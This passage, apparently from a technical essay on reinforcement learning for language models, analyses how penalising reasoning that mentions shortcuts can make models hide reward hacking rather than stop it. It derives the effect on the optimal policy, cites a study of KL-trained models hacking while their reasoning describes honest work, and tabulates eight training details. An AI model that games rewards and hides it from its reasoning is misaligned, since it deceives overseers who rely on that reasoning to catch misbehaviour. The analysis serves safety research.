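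If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of hacks the model openly discussed would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking-related words would then reflect a change in how the model described its work, while hacking became more common.

Pressure of this kind changes the objective if it affects only some of the responses to a prompt. Divide a response into its reasoning $c$ and its answer $a$. Suppose the intended reward depends only on the answer, but training also subtracts $\lambda$ whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, with $m(c) = 1$ in that case and 0 otherwise. With a KL penalty, the best policy becomes

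$$\pi^*(c, a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(c, a \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,a) - \lambda\, m(c)}{\beta}\right)$$

Without the added penalty, the relative probabilities of different reasoning for the same answer stay as they were in the reference policy. The penalty multiplies the odds of silent over open reasoning by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. A rise in the silent share from 11.2% to 36.4% requires a factor of 4.5, or a $\lambda$ of about $1.5\beta$. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, a penalty of 0.076 points would be enough. These values only illustrate the mechanism, since Google's run may have used a different objective and may not have reached its optimum.

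An unbiased gradient would not have prevented this, because training would still have optimized the wrong reward. The change is also hard to notice from the reasoning alone, since the reasoning looks the same whether the model has stopped taking shortcuts or is hiding them.

A KL penalty may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, possibly because the penalty also applies to the reasoning and the reference policy rarely writes an open plan to cheat.

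### The eight details compared

The last column of the table grades the evidence for each detail's practical effect and gives the setting it comes from.

| Detail | Assumption touched | Preserving or changing | Condition | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening token rewards and giving unfinished answers a fixed score | Only a constant shared by all responses is harmless; rewards do not depend on the batch | Changing | Whitening adds no length bias if all responses have equally many rewarded tokens; the fixed score has no effect if every response ends | Weak: one RLHF comparison fits the predicted length effect but does not isolate it |
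| Clipping or squashing reward-model scores | Rewards are bounded | Changing | Hard clipping is preserving if no score passes the limits | Moderate: several RLHF tests, but few compare methods at equal KL |
| Putting the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss | The gradient is unbiased | k1 in the reward is preserving; k3 in the loss is changing | k1 needs fresh samples and no later division by the group's spread | Strong for which versions collapse, mixed for which stable version is best: checked answers |
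| Clipping the probability ratio | Steps are small; the gradient is unbiased | Preserving with small steps | Ratios stay inside the limits; outside them, clipping can bias the gradient | Strong for effects on entropy, disputed for gains from random rewards: checked answers |
| Dividing the loss by response length | The gradient is unbiased | Preserving in the ideal case | The KL penalty is in the reward, the baseline is exact and the policy can represent any distribution | Moderate for longer wrong answers, mixed for accuracy: checked answers |
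| Dividing by the spread of scores within a prompt | Rewards do not depend on the other samples | Changing in general | Preserving for right-or-wrong rewards if there is no KL penalty and one policy can solve every prompt | Mixed for accuracy with checked answers; limited but direct evidence of harm with reward-model scores |
| Averaging token log-probabilities in DPO | The implicit reward uses the whole response's log-probability | Changing | Preserving if all responses have the same length and $\beta$ is rescaled | Weak for DPO, moderate for SimPO: human or model preferences |
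| Sampling and training with different probabilities | Samples come from the policy in the formula | Changing | Preserving if both programs compute the same probabilities | Strong for instability, because matching the arithmetic alone prevented collapse: checked answers |
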